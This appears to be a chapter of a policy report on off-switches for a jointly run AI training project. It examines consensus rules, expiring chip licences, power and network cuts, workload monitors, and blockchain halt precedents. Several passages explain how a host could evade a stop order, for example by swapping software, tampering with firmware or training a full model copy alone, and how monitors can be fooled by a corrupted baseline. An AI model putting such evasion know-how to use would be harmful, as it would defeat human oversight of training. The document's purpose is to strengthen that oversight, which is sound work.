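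France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They wanted the process to finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October and before the resolution's main provisions expired on 18 October. South Korea, which held the presidency in September, introduced the required draft on 8 September. On 19 September, according to the UN's account, four members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained. The draft was five votes short, so nobody had to use a veto. The UN reported that a week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia or China would almost certainly have vetoed an ordinary resolution to reimpose them.

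As a voting rule, the snapback worked as its drafters intended, but its validity is still disputed. Iran argued that the three European states had broken the deal and so were no longer participants with a right to complain. Russia added that they had skipped the joint commission. The three states had taken the matter there in January 2020 but then left it open with no deadline, so each side had some evidence for its position. The British representative replied that the resolution requires only that a participant give notice of what it believes is a serious breach.

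An earlier dispute was also about who counts as a participant. The United States tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. In a document circulated by the UN (2020), it argued that the resolution named it as a participant and that leaving had not changed this. Most Council members dismissed the attempt.

A treaty on a training run can prevent some of this by naming the custodians who may withhold consent, stating the only procedure by which one can lose that right, and requiring no preliminary steps whose completion someone could dispute. Technology also helps, because a site that stops when it runs out of signed messages will do so regardless of anyone's legal opinion, and a custodian's standing depends only on whether its key still works.

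The aftermath is more discouraging. In December 2025, Security Council Report wrote that China and Russia considered all the sanctions to have ended permanently on 18 October. The UN's Secretariat and most members of the Council have treated the sanctions as back in force, but the permanent members were still arguing about it in June 2026, according to the UN. The snapback should also have revived a panel of independent experts to report violations. The Council can appoint such a panel only by consensus (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*), and for a year it appointed nobody. The dispute also delayed the choice of leaders for the Council's committees (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*).

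Eleven members supported a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed it on 17 September 2026. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) quotes the American deputy ambassador complaining that the Council had lost its main source of impartial reporting on violations. Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that two weeks later the United States was pushing for a new multilateral body to do the monitoring.

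The drafters had reversed the usual rule for imposing sanctions but kept it for monitoring them, so two states that could not block the sanctions could still prevent anyone from monitoring them. A project that made halting easy but required consensus to appoint inspectors would have the same weakness, because a member could allow the halt and then block the inspectors needed to confirm that its chips were idle.

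### Reverse consensus at the World Trade Organization

Trade diplomats went further than Resolution 2231. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, a panel of experts judged each dispute, and its report took effect only if all the parties, including the loser, accepted it. *Arrested norm development* notes that in 1988 the European Economic Community admitted that this might seem "illogical". Since 1995, the WTO has had to set up panels and adopt their reports unless all its members agree not to, a rule that a WTO brochure calls "reverse consensus".

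At the WTO, one member's support is enough to adopt a ruling, and every member must object to block it. The winner of a case will hardly ever object, so adoption is close to automatic. If a project's inspectors could halt training under the same rule, the halt would stand unless every member voted to overturn it, including the one that had raised the alarm. The WTO could accept such a strong bias toward adoption because neutral experts had already examined the case. The snapback requires no such review, since a participant needs only to believe that there was a breach. A designer who makes a halt this hard to overturn should be careful about who can start one.

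Reverse consensus, too, covers only some of the decisions that dispute settlement depends on. Article 2 of the WTO's rules on disputes (text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database) requires ordinary consensus for the rest, including appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals against panel reports. The United States has blocked new appointments for years because it thinks the body exceeded its powers, and since the end of 2019 the body has had too few members to hear a case. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 WTO members to start filling the vacancies. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), this was the 102nd attempt, and it failed like the others.

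A losing government can now appeal to a body that cannot hear the case, and the WTO's members cannot adopt the panel's report while the appeal is pending. So one member has restored much of the veto that reverse consensus took away, without breaking that rule. Some members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals instead, but their agreement doesn't bind the rest.

Appointments were the weak point in both organisations. A treaty for a training run could deal with this by letting inspectors stay in office until their successors arrive, and by having a named official fill any seat on which the members haven't agreed within, say, 30 days. It could also require a current report from the inspectors each month for training to continue, so that a member that blocks their appointment stops the run instead of freeing it from supervision. Members who want the run to finish would then have a reason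 to fill the seats quickly. But a member that wants to stop the run could do so alone by blocking appointments, so a treaty that requires more than one member to stop the run also needs the named official to fill empty seats.

### "Always" and "never" in nuclear command

Armed forces with nuclear weapons have struggled to ensure that the weapons always work when the legitimate authority orders their use and never work otherwise. Peter Feaver, a political scientist, called this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Locks, codes and rules that require two people to act together help prevent unauthorized use, but each adds another way for the weapons to fail when a genuine order comes.

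Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, described how the United States sets these numbers for its Minuteman missiles. Five underground crews control a squadron of fifty missiles, and any two crews can launch them, so stopping a launch would require four crews to refuse. With n = 5 and k = 2, the squadron can still fire after losing three crews to an attack or a mutiny. The crews also need launch codes, which are meant to prevent an unauthorised launch. They receive the codes only with the order, which only the President can decide to give.

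Continuing a training run is the counterpart of launching a nuclear weapon, because it is the act that may be impossible to undo. A default-stop design with a high k favours "never": the run stops unless there is broad and recent consent to continue. Nuclear planners can't require such consent, since an enemy could then disarm them by cutting their communications. They instead decide in advance what commanders may or should do if they lose contact. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine captains what to do if the government no longer exists.

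The members of a joint AI project would feel the same pressure in a milder form. With a stop threshold of two, a rival could halt their run by jamming two custodians' links or bribing two officials to miss a deadline. If the members believed they were in a race, some would be tempted to sign months of renewals in advance or let a computer sign them automatically. A custodian that did so would then count as consenting even if it did nothing further. If six of the nine did this under a six-of-nine rule, training would again continue by default, whatever the treaty required. The renewal messages therefore need to be impossible to sign early, for instance because each must include a random number that the sites publish only that week. The custodians also need some way to check that a person is still making the decision.

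## Make a stop order take effect at every site

Once the custodians have voted for a halt or failed to renew their consent, the members still have to stop the chips. They can stop merging a site's work, let its chips' licences run out, send an off command, cut its power or its cables, or destroy the hardware. Each measure takes more away from the site than the one before, but harsher measures aren't always harder for an unwilling host to block.

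*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable today to speculative. It rates physical inspection and coarse power monitoring as deployable today. Off-switches built into chips are one level above speculative, meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. It rates joint control of a training run by several parties as speculative. A multinational project that wants off-switches under joint control would therefore need mechanisms from the two lowest levels.

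| Means | Who must cooperate | Can the host block it? | How the other members can tell | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt command in the training software | Each site's operator | Yes, by running other software | Updates stop, though the site may be training alone | Ordinary engineering |
| Chip licences that lapse | Chipmakers beforehand, then enough custodians to withhold renewal | Only by defeating the chips' protection | No new licence exists; power draw falls | A weak version within about three years; a strong one needs research |
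| Remote off command | The host | Yes, by stopping the signal | Signed acknowledgement; power draw falls | Works today at a willing site |
| Cutting power | The host and the site's operator | Yes | Meters, thermal images, cameras | Today |
| Cutting network links | Any member, at its own end | No, but the site may carry on alone | Traffic stops | Today |
| Destroying chips | The host, unless the chips depend on a key held abroad | Usually | Inspectors count the remains | By hand, today |

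### A halt has to be a separate command

If Norway withdraws its site, the run it shares with Canada and Japan won't stop, because the synchroniser treats the loss as a hardware failure and keeps merging the other two sites' work.

The same fault tolerance can undo a halt that all three governments agree on. If they shut down their sites one by one and the last operator is an hour late, the last site keeps training for that hour and has the newest weights. Any site that someone switches back on during that hour will automatically catch up from it. Large clusters also usually have software that restarts failed jobs automatically.

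The software therefore has to distinguish a halted run from a broken one. A halt should be a signed message to the synchroniser and every site. A site that receives it would save its state, stop, and log the halt in a record that the recovery software checks before restarting anything. The synchroniser would accept no more work until it received a signed order to resume. Since the message might not arrive, sites should also stop if a set number of merges pass without a valid signature. In INTELLECT-1, whose copies merged every 38 minutes, a limit of two merges would have stopped a site about 76 minutes after its last signed merge.

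None of this stops a host that has taken over its site from installing different software and training its full copy of the model alone. The other members would see its updates stop, just as they would if it had obeyed. Every design should have a halt command because it is so easy to add, but it only works if the hosts are willing to obey it.

### Chip licences that lapse

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip that needs regular permission to keep working. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks are spread throughout the chip, and each controls a simple operation that the chip can't do without. Every block has an allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. To top up its allowance, the block generates a random number and sends it out. The authoriser signs that number and returns it as a licence, and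 the block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its wiring. If the allowance reaches zero, the block shuts off its operation and the chip can no longer compute correctly. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use around half a percent of the transistors in an NVIDIA H100.

In a joint project, the custodians would sign the licences together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests licences that all or a majority of a group of governments must sign. Custodians could then stop the run by withholding enough signatures to block a licence.

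The signature rule could still let a site keep running after a stop order. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion paper, considers licences that need a signature from only one of several major states, so that all of them would have to refuse before a chip stopped. This protects chip owners from political abuse. But in a joint training run, it would let a host that was one of those states license its own site indefinitely.

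Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms like these blocks would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips containing them would take another four years to become widespread. Ansari also suspects that each block would need more than 40,000 transistors to include protection against physical attacks.

A weaker version could come sooner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a global "Compute Pause Button" that includes licences existing chips would enforce through their firmware, the low-level software that controls them. Each licence would cover a fixed amount of computation, and a regulator would pause training by refusing to renew the licence. Licences can be delivered on a physical drive, so the scheme also works at sites with no internet connection.

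Al Ramiah and colleagues expect firmware licences to take less than a year but rate their resistance to tampering as low. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to three years and think such licences are very unlikely to withstand tampering by a state, though cameras inside the data centre might make up for that. This is a serious weakness for a joint project, because the host state is the party most likely to tamper with the chips.

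Either version needs the chipmakers' help, which is uncertain even for simpler features. In March 2026, an American industry group called a proposed requirement for chips to verify their location "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Congressman Bill Foster says NVIDIA, a member of the group, told him privately that the requirement was feasible.

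A lapsed licence can slow a chip instead of stopping it completely. In a RAND design that Ansari describes, the chip falls back to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, a month's training would take more than eight years, but the machines could presumably still save the run's progress and respond to inspectors' queries.

### When communications fail

Forethought's plan and the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy both give governments off-switches that work from abroad. Such a switch could send a stop signal or withhold a licence. A signal has to pass through a country, a network and a building that the host controls, so the host could block it. Petrie and colleagues conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off-switch, because a chip's owner decides what information reaches the chip.

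The drawback of licences is that they delay a halt. If each licence lasts V days and the chips renew it every r days, a site that loses contact will keep running for at least V − r days. So will a site whose custodians refuse to renew, because the chips receive no renewal in either case. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that engineers have time to restore contact by another route, such as a satellite link. With V = 7 and r = 1, the run continues through any outage shorter than six days, but a halt takes six to seven days, which is up to 8% of a 90-day run. Reducing V to two days shortens the halt to between one and two days, but leaves engineers only a day to restore contact.

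A stop command sent over a working link takes effect within seconds. If the link is down or the host blocks the command, the chips keep running, whereas a licence will eventually stop them. A project can use both. Its members would send the command immediately, require a signed acknowledgement from every site, and rely on the licences to stop any site that didn't answer. Within minutes they would know which sites hadn't answered, but not whether the cause was a fault or a refusal.

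### A switch that works from abroad is also a target

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA objects that kill switches create single points of failure. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. NVIDIA has a commercial interest here, but governments worry too. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese regulators had summoned the company over fears that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. NVIDIA denied that its chips have backdoors. Ansari expects many states to find it unacceptable for anyone abroad to hold such a power, and therefore rates remote disablement as politically speculative.

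An attacker who steals the key for stop commands can halt the run. One who steals the key for licences can keep it running when the custodians want it to stop, and one who destroys every copy of that key can disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends splitting the authority to sign among independent parties, keeping keys in certified secure hardware and using different keys for different batches of chips. A joint project could give each site its own key, so that losing one key wouldn't affect the other sites.

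The designer can also limit the damage from a false halt. If a command can only pause training, a forged one delays training by the time it takes to authenticate an order to resume. Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset", a list of safe tasks that chips may always perform without a licence, such as running an approved model with its safeguards on. A false halt would then interrupt training but not, say, a hospital's use of an existing model on the same chips. The baseline needs great care, though, because it would be hard to force owners to install a fix for a loophole found later.

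### Cutting power and cables

Cutting the power stops chips from training and takes no new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe disconnecting an entire data centre from its main and backup supplies, or unplugging only the AI servers. They advise against housing other important computing in the same building, since a full shutdown would stop that too. The host has to agree to any shutdown, because the breakers and the substation are on its territory. The other members could station their own staff beside the breakers. The host could remove those staff, but it could hardly do so in secret.

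Suddenly cutting power at this scale endangers the grid. DCD Magazine's *A French Revolution* reports that 60 data centres in Northern Virginia, together using 1,500 megawatts, once dropped off the grid at the same moment, and network operators had to take drastic action to avoid widespread blackouts. A few frontier sites could together draw that much. The stop procedure should therefore let the chips finish computing, then lower the load in steps agreed with the grid operator, and only then open the breakers.

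A power cut works well with Petrie's licences because a chip's allowance is zero whenever it powers on. A host that restored the electricity would still need newly signed licences before it could train.

Cutting the network requires less cooperation from the host. Norway can disconnect its end of a cable to Canada whether or not Canada agrees. This stops a run that divides the model's layers between countries, but a Canadian site with a full copy of the model continues training alone. The cut also blocks any later stop command, so the members should send the command and wait for acknowledgements before they disconnect. A site that relies on expiring licences will still run out of them after the cut, unless someone delivers new ones by another route.

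### Disabling chips for good

The host can destroy its chips by hand while inspectors watch and check serial numbers. This makes no sense for a temporary halt, and a host that has decided to keep training won't do it.

Petrie and colleagues describe a sealed enclosure around the chip that could blow microscopic fuses inside it if anyone tried to break in. They keep this mechanism separate from the processor that checks licences so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A joint project should probably accept this trade-off, which means that neither the members nor a hijacker can use the mechanism to destroy chips from abroad.

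A licensing system lets the custodians disable chips permanently, even if nobody designed it to. If six of nine custodians must sign each licence, and four destroy their key shares and no backups exist, nobody can issue a licence again. Every chip that depends on that key stops for good once its allowance runs out, and no host can block this. But this would also disable the sites of members that had obeyed the halt, and nobody could reverse it after a false alarm. Petrie recommends backups as protection against sabotage. They would also remove this option, which gives most projects another reason to have them.

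### Confirming that every site has stopped

Inspectors can check fairly easily that a site is completely off. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Electricity meters show when a load of that size disappears, and satellites can detect the building cooling. Inspectors also need to know about any generators on the site. If the rest of the data centre keeps running, the operator can take the AI chips out of their racks and stack them on a table in view of a camera. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, that a pause today would have to rely on these methods. It would probably mean shutting data centres down and checking them with inspectors and satellites.

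Hosts won't want to leave so many expensive chips idle. They will ask to use them for inference, which means running finished models, and the other members will then need to distinguish inference from training. Kimpson (2026) tested one way to do this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. A Rogowski coil, a loop around the power cable, measured the current flowing to a GPU, and a statistical model fitted to the current during idling and inference flagged any other pattern. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid among periods of inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

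That error rate is very good for one chip, but with a sensor on each of 100,000 chips, it would give inspectors more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could still recognise a restart, because training a large model uses thousands of chips at once. In any three seconds there would be about nine false alarms, while a restart on a third of the chips would set off many thousands. This assumes that false alarms are independent, but a new version of the inference software could trigger every sensor at the same time.

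The monitor also depends on the recording of permitted work it learned from. If the recording leaves out some of that work, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly, which everyone will notice. A corrupt recording is worse, because the monitor can fail to detect training without any sign that something is wrong. Members other than the host should supervise the recording.

Licences provide a separate check. If a new licence needs signatures from six of nine custodians, any four who signed nothing can together be sure that no valid new licence exists, unless someone has stolen key shares. Network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, could show whether sites are still exchanging updates. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that existing data centres can add them inside the building and on its outside connections.

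None of this equipment is ready to be the only evidence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states could probably get around chip features, taps and power sensors until there is much more research. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need little preparation, but it is unclear how well they work. Taps and sensors also cover only the chips that a host has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposes recording a cluster's traffic as evidence of how it uses its chips, does not cover undeclared chips.

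*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a failed check, even at a declared site, may result from cheating, a random hardware error or a mistake in the checking software. Excusing every failure as a malfunction would give a cheat little to fear, but the agreement will soon collapse if the members treat every failure as a violation. They should measure the rate of false alarms before the run begins and agree on what happens after an alarm, for example an inspection within 12 hours. Baker and colleagues note that if a host refuses to let the inspectors in, states could presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The treaty should make that presumption explicit.

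## Learn from networks built to have no off switch

Most of the off-switches that a joint project might want depend on hardware that nobody has built yet, but blockchain networks offer practical evidence. Their designers intended that nobody could stop them, but their operators have stopped or overruled them many times.

A blockchain is a ledger, usually of who owns which coins. Many computers keep identical copies of it and add entries in batches called blocks. In Bitcoin, operators called miners compete to add the next block by using computing power, and if the chain splits, the software follows the branch that took the most computation to produce. In most newer networks, operators called validators vote on each block, with votes weighted by stake, the coins pledged to each validator.

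### Bitcoin's two repairs

On 15 August 2010, a bug let someone create 184 billion bitcoins, although there were never supposed to be more than 21 million. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, released a fix within five hours of the discovery, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident*. Miners who installed the fix ignored the bad block and built a new branch from the block before it, while others kept extending the old branch. LearnBitcoin, an educational site, reports that the new branch overtook the old one about 15 hours after the bad block. Every computer on the network then switched to the new branch automatically, even those still running the faulty software, and 53 blocks of history disappeared.

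In March 2013, the network split by accident. Version 0.8 accepted an unusually large block that older versions rejected, so miners on the two sides began building separate ledgers. *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* (Andresen, 2013) puts about 60% of the mining power on the new version's side. To end the split, the miners with the newest software had to go back to the previous version. Many old computers would never have accepted the new branch, however long it grew, whereas every version would accept the old branch once it was ahead. One developer had mistakenly emailed the others to recommend what seemed the obvious remedy, which was for everyone else to upgrade.

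CITP's *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork*, from a technology policy centre at Princeton, reconstructs the night of the split from the developers' chat log. The developers took 39 minutes from first suspecting a split to agree that miners should downgrade from version 0.8. BTC Guild, a pool of miners with 20% to 30% of the network's mining power, was big enough to decide alone which branch won. Its operator happened to be online, offered to downgrade, waited for the developers to agree and then switched at considerable cost. A second pool, Slush, also switched. A few developers held a key for sending alerts to every computer on the network, and they used it to tell miners to stop using version 0.8. During the response, one pool operator had to take the kids to school and another had a plane to catch in 20 minutes. According to LearnBitcoin's *BIP 50*, the split lasted nearly eight hours. Miners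 on the abandoned branch lost 24 blocks.

Vitalik Buterin, who later co-founded Ethereum, argued that the intervention was unnecessary because Bitcoin would have carried on without it and users of the old version would just have had to upgrade. CITP counters that the split would then have lasted for days, giving thieves time to spend the same coins on both branches. It also thinks thousands of small miners could hardly have made the switch, since each would have waited for the others to go first.

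Andresen reports that the developers then checked who held the alert keys, made sure these people could reach one another and covered enough time zones, and scheduled a weekly test alert on a trial network. A multinational training project could copy all of this for almost nothing.

### A month to reverse one theft

On 17 June 2016, a thief began draining The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. The thief took about 3.6 million ether, then worth $50 million to $60 million. During the attack, Buterin reported in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that the coins had landed in an offshoot of the fund. Developers believed that nobody could withdraw them before 14 July, which would leave much more time to respond than most blockchain thefts do.

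The first plan was to freeze the funds. Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, announced software that let miners vote by raising or lowering a limit on block size. If the limit was at or below a set value about six days later, miners with the new software would refuse any transaction that moved the funds. Miners who didn't update counted as voting against. Four days after the announcement, Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, warned that the freezing code would let an attacker make miners do large amounts of unpaid computation. Lange suggested voting against the freeze until someone found a better solution.

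The second plan was to change Ethereum's rules so that the coins moved to a contract from which the fund's investors could claim them. The Ethereum Foundation would not make that decision itself. According to Wilcke's *To fork or not to fork* (2016), a vote among coin holders would decide only the default setting in the most important piece of Ethereum software, and each operator could override it. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reports that the vote was 87% in favour. The change took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. It moved about 12 million ether, including coins that friendly hackers had taken to keep them from the thief, and roughly 85% of miners adopted it, according to Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016).

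Opponents of the change did not have to accept it. They issued a declaration of independence and kept the original ledger running under the name Ethereum Classic, with the thief's coins intact. It still exists, though its following has always been far smaller than the main network's. The majority could decide which ledger most people would call Ethereum, but it could not shut down the other one.

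### Halts by phone, firewall and council

Later interventions were much faster. On 6 October 2022, an attacker forged messages to BNB Chain, a network associated with the exchange Binance, and withdrew coins worth $566 million. BNB Chain (2022) said the next day that "decentralized chains are not designed to be stopped", but that it had contacted the validators one by one to halt the network. There were 44 validators, 26 of them active, in different time zones, which slowed the halt.

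The delay let the attacker move some $137 million to other networks before the halt trapped the rest. Nansen's *BNB Chain’s Cross-Chain Bridge Exploit Explained* puts the first forged withdrawal at 18:26 UTC. Soon after 18:36, the attacker had borrowed about $147 million in other currencies, using the forged coins as collateral. The attacker made a second withdrawal at 20:43, and the halt came about three hours after the first withdrawal. The Block's *BNB Chain resumes service after hacker siphons at least $100 million* (2022) reported that the network was running again within hours. Blockworks' *What It Takes to Halt a ‘Decentralized’ Blockchain Like Binance* compares the episode to Facebook taking its site down for maintenance.

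Bittensor is a blockchain network for decentralised AI projects, so its halt in July 2024 is especially relevant here. At 19:06 UTC on 2 July, a thief who had planted malicious code in a software package began emptying users' wallets. The Opentensor Foundation, which develops the network, noticed unusual transfers at 19:26. Within 15 minutes it had stopped the whole network by putting the validators behind a firewall, so that no other computer could connect to them. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) mentions no vote before the Foundation acted. The thief kept about $8 million, and transactions were still suspended a day and a half later.

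Sui's validators went further and took money back. On 22 May 2025, an attacker stole $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the network, and validators froze $162 million of it by refusing the attacker's transactions. They then voted on a software change to recover the frozen coins without the attacker's key. The rules in Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) required more than half of the stake to vote yes or no, and more of it to vote yes than no. Just over a quarter of the stake could have passed the change, but 90.9% voted yes, and the vote closed on 29 May, as Jakobson reported in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*. The change allowed only two transactions, both specified in advance. The money went into a wallet that needed four of six keys, with two each held by Cetus, the foundation and an outside auditor.

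Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a twelve-member emergency council that can change its core software immediately if nine members agree. On 18 April 2026, thieves took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a finance project, and moved some $71 million of it to Arbitrum. Three days later, the council installed a function that let it act as the thieves' account, moved the coins out and removed the function, all in one step. According to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), the network had no downtime. Only a vote of Arbitrum's coin holders can release the money.

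Users mostly applauded. But in the discussion under Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), several asked what would stop nine people from using the same power in a less clear case. The council had published no criteria for using it. A joint AI project that gives a small emergency group the power to halt should first write criteria for using that power, and should prefer powers as narrow as Sui's.

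Attackers can also gain control through votes. In 2026, someone spent $20,200 on voting tokens in Neutron, a nearly abandoned network, and used them to take over applications holding $9.5 million. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* reports that validators of the connected Cosmos Hub paused their entire network for about 24 hours and moved 1.73 million of its coins out of the attacker's wallet. Companies that run validators jointly own the wallet that received the coins.

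| Network | Trigger | Who acted, and how many | Time taken | What they reversed or froze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, August 2010 | Bug created 184 billion coins | Miners with most of the computing power | About 15 hours | 53 blocks |
| Bitcoin, March 2013 | Two software versions disagreed | A handful of developers, then two mining pools | 39 minutes to agree, nearly 8 hours in all | 24 blocks |
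| Ethereum, July 2016 | Theft of 3.6 million ether | 87% in a holders' vote; 85% of miners followed | 33 days | Moved 12 million ether |
| BNB Chain, October 2022 | Forged withdrawals of $566 million | 26 active validators, contacted singly | About 3 hours | Froze about $430 million |
| Bittensor, July 2024 | Theft of $8 million | One foundation | 35 minutes | Stopped all transactions |
| Sui, May 2025 | Theft of $223 million | Validators; 90.9% of stake voted yes | 7 days to the end of the vote | Recovered $162 million |
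| Arbitrum, April 2026 | Theft of $292 million | At least 9 of 12 council members | 3 days | Moved $71 million |
| Cosmos Hub, 2026 | Takeover of applications holding $9.5 million | Validators | Paused for about 24 hours | Moved 1.73 million coins |

By late 2026, such halts had become almost routine. Berachain's validators had stopped their network in November 2025 (The Block, *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork*, 2025). In 2026, MANTRA Chain halted on 21 August (Crowdfund Insider, *MANTRA Chain Suspends Network and Freezes Transactions Following Detected Incident*, 2026). Cronos followed on 30 August, when its validators halted it within minutes of detecting a theft (Crowdfund Insider, *Cronos Blockchain Halts After Tectonic Exploit Leaves Most Funds Stranded On-Chain*, 2026). Initia halted on 23 October (Stone, *Initia Halts Its Blockchain After a $2.6M Minting Exploit*,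 2026). The closest case to a precautionary pause in AI training came around 1 December, when the Cosmos Hub stopped again, this time to repair a flaw that nobody had yet exploited (CoinLab, *Cosmos Hub validators halt chain to patch a vulnerability*, 2026).

### When the operators would rather continue

In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit and began converting it to bitcoin through THORChain, a network for swapping currencies. Three operators' votes halted the swaps, but four votes could undo a halt, and other operators cast them almost at once. The Defiant's *Should THORChain Have Processed Bybit Hack Funds?* reports that 72% of the stolen money went through the network, which earned $5.5 million from it. THORChain University's *TCU THORChain Updates Feb 2025* (2025) says that some operators wanted a pause to write code that would deal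 with the problem, while others preferred to keep the swaps running.

The same operators could halt activity on the network when they chose to. A month earlier, when THORChain's lending business turned out to be insolvent, they had frozen withdrawals, locking up almost $100 million of their users' money. Chainflip, a competitor, changed its software to keep the Bybit hackers out, according to The Defiant's *Bybit Hackers Launder Funds Through Thorchain Shattering Daily Volume Record*.

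The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, which has no clear rule for ending a pause, leaves room for the same quick reversal.

Tornado Cash is a harder case because nobody could have stopped it. It is a set of programs on Ethereum that mix users' coins to hide where they came from, and its developers had given up the ability to change the core programs. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, which made it illegal for Americans to use. Many companies cut off access, but the programs kept running. In November 2024, a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, because unchangeable code that nobody controls is not anyone's property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. A Dutch court had meanwhile convicted one developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering. Governments could deter users and punish a developer, but there was nobody they could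 order to switch the programs off.

### Why the halts worked, and how far the lesson goes

The successful interventions needed few people: one foundation at Bittensor, nine council members at Arbitrum, and two mining pools plus some developers for Bitcoin in 2013. Those people could reach one another, and intervening was in their interest because a theft or a broken ledger threatened the value of the coins they held and earned.

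Whether people have an incentive to stop the network seems to matter most. THORChain had the same operators and switch in January and February 2025, and only the incentive changed. Similarly, CITP points out that the Bitcoin developers who settled the 2013 split within an hour failed for years to resolve a dispute over the maximum block size. The split came from a bug that had a correct fix, whereas block size affected businesses differently.

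A joint training run with three or nine host states easily meets the conditions about numbers and communication. It may well fail the one about interest, because the members have paid for the model and want it finished, and some will believe they are in a race. They could also easily disagree about what an alarming test result means, whereas a theft is visible on a public ledger within minutes.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the record. Thefts and halts make the news, but proposed halts that find no support usually don't, so nobody knows how many attempts fail. Networks with few validators are overrepresented among the successes because they are easier to stop. Some of the networks were never very decentralised; Arbitrum's council, for instance, had its powers by design. The Bitcoin and Ethereum cases date from when those networks were young and much smaller. Tornado Cash is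 the best test of a system that truly had no one in charge, and the attempt to stop it failed.

The technical side is more encouraging, because many newer blockchains stop by default. On Sui and the Cosmos Hub, nothing goes through without the approval of validators holding more than two thirds of the stake. If validators holding a third of the stake do nothing, the ledger stops. With nine equal custodians, the same rule would require seven to approve for a training run to continue, so any three could stop it. The run's synchroniser could apply this rule by merging work only with fresh signatures from seven custodians. Google's version of DiLoCo, by contrast, can carry on with a single group of chips.

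But a halt is easier to enforce on a blockchain than on a training run, because a coin is worth something only if other people recognise the ledger it appears on. A validator that carries on alone after a halt produces coins nobody wants, and the dissenters who kept Ethereum Classic going ended up with a much less valuable currency. Model weights are useful to whoever has them, so if Norway keeps training after Canada and Japan have stopped, their disapproval doesn't make its model any worse. The blockchain cases are therefore decent evidence that a few operators can halt a shared system quickly when they want to, but very weak evidence that a majority can make a determined minority stop.

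### Networks that train AI models

Several startups want to train AI models in much the same way, on machines that contributors around the world provide. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent had together raised about $145 million, including $50 million for Nous Research and $20 million for Prime Intellect. Nous Research had trained a model about as large as Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1. Both models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size, though the startups were mainly trying to show that the method works.

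Covenant-72B, from the Templar project, is about seven times as large but far from the frontier. Training it took about one and a half times as many operations as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and about a thousandth as many as Grok 4, which is more than a year old. Training methods have improved a great deal since 2020, so Covenant-72B is a better model than the comparison with GPT-3 suggests. But large companies can use the same improvements, so Kryś and colleagues expect them to stay ahead. Prime Intellect had hoped to reach the level of OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. It released INTELLECT-3 that November, after training it on 512 GPUs in a single conventional cluster.

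For now, somebody can stop most of these runs. Prime Intellect coordinated the work on INTELLECT-1, which it reported never used more than 14 machines at once, drawn from 30 providers. Psyche, the Nous Research network, assigns work through a program on the Solana blockchain, but whoever sets up a run can pause it with one command. Templar trained Covenant-72B through Bittensor, the network that a single foundation had stopped in 15 minutes. A halt there would leave contributors' GPUs on but stop their pay and the shared record of their work, and most would presumably lose interest.

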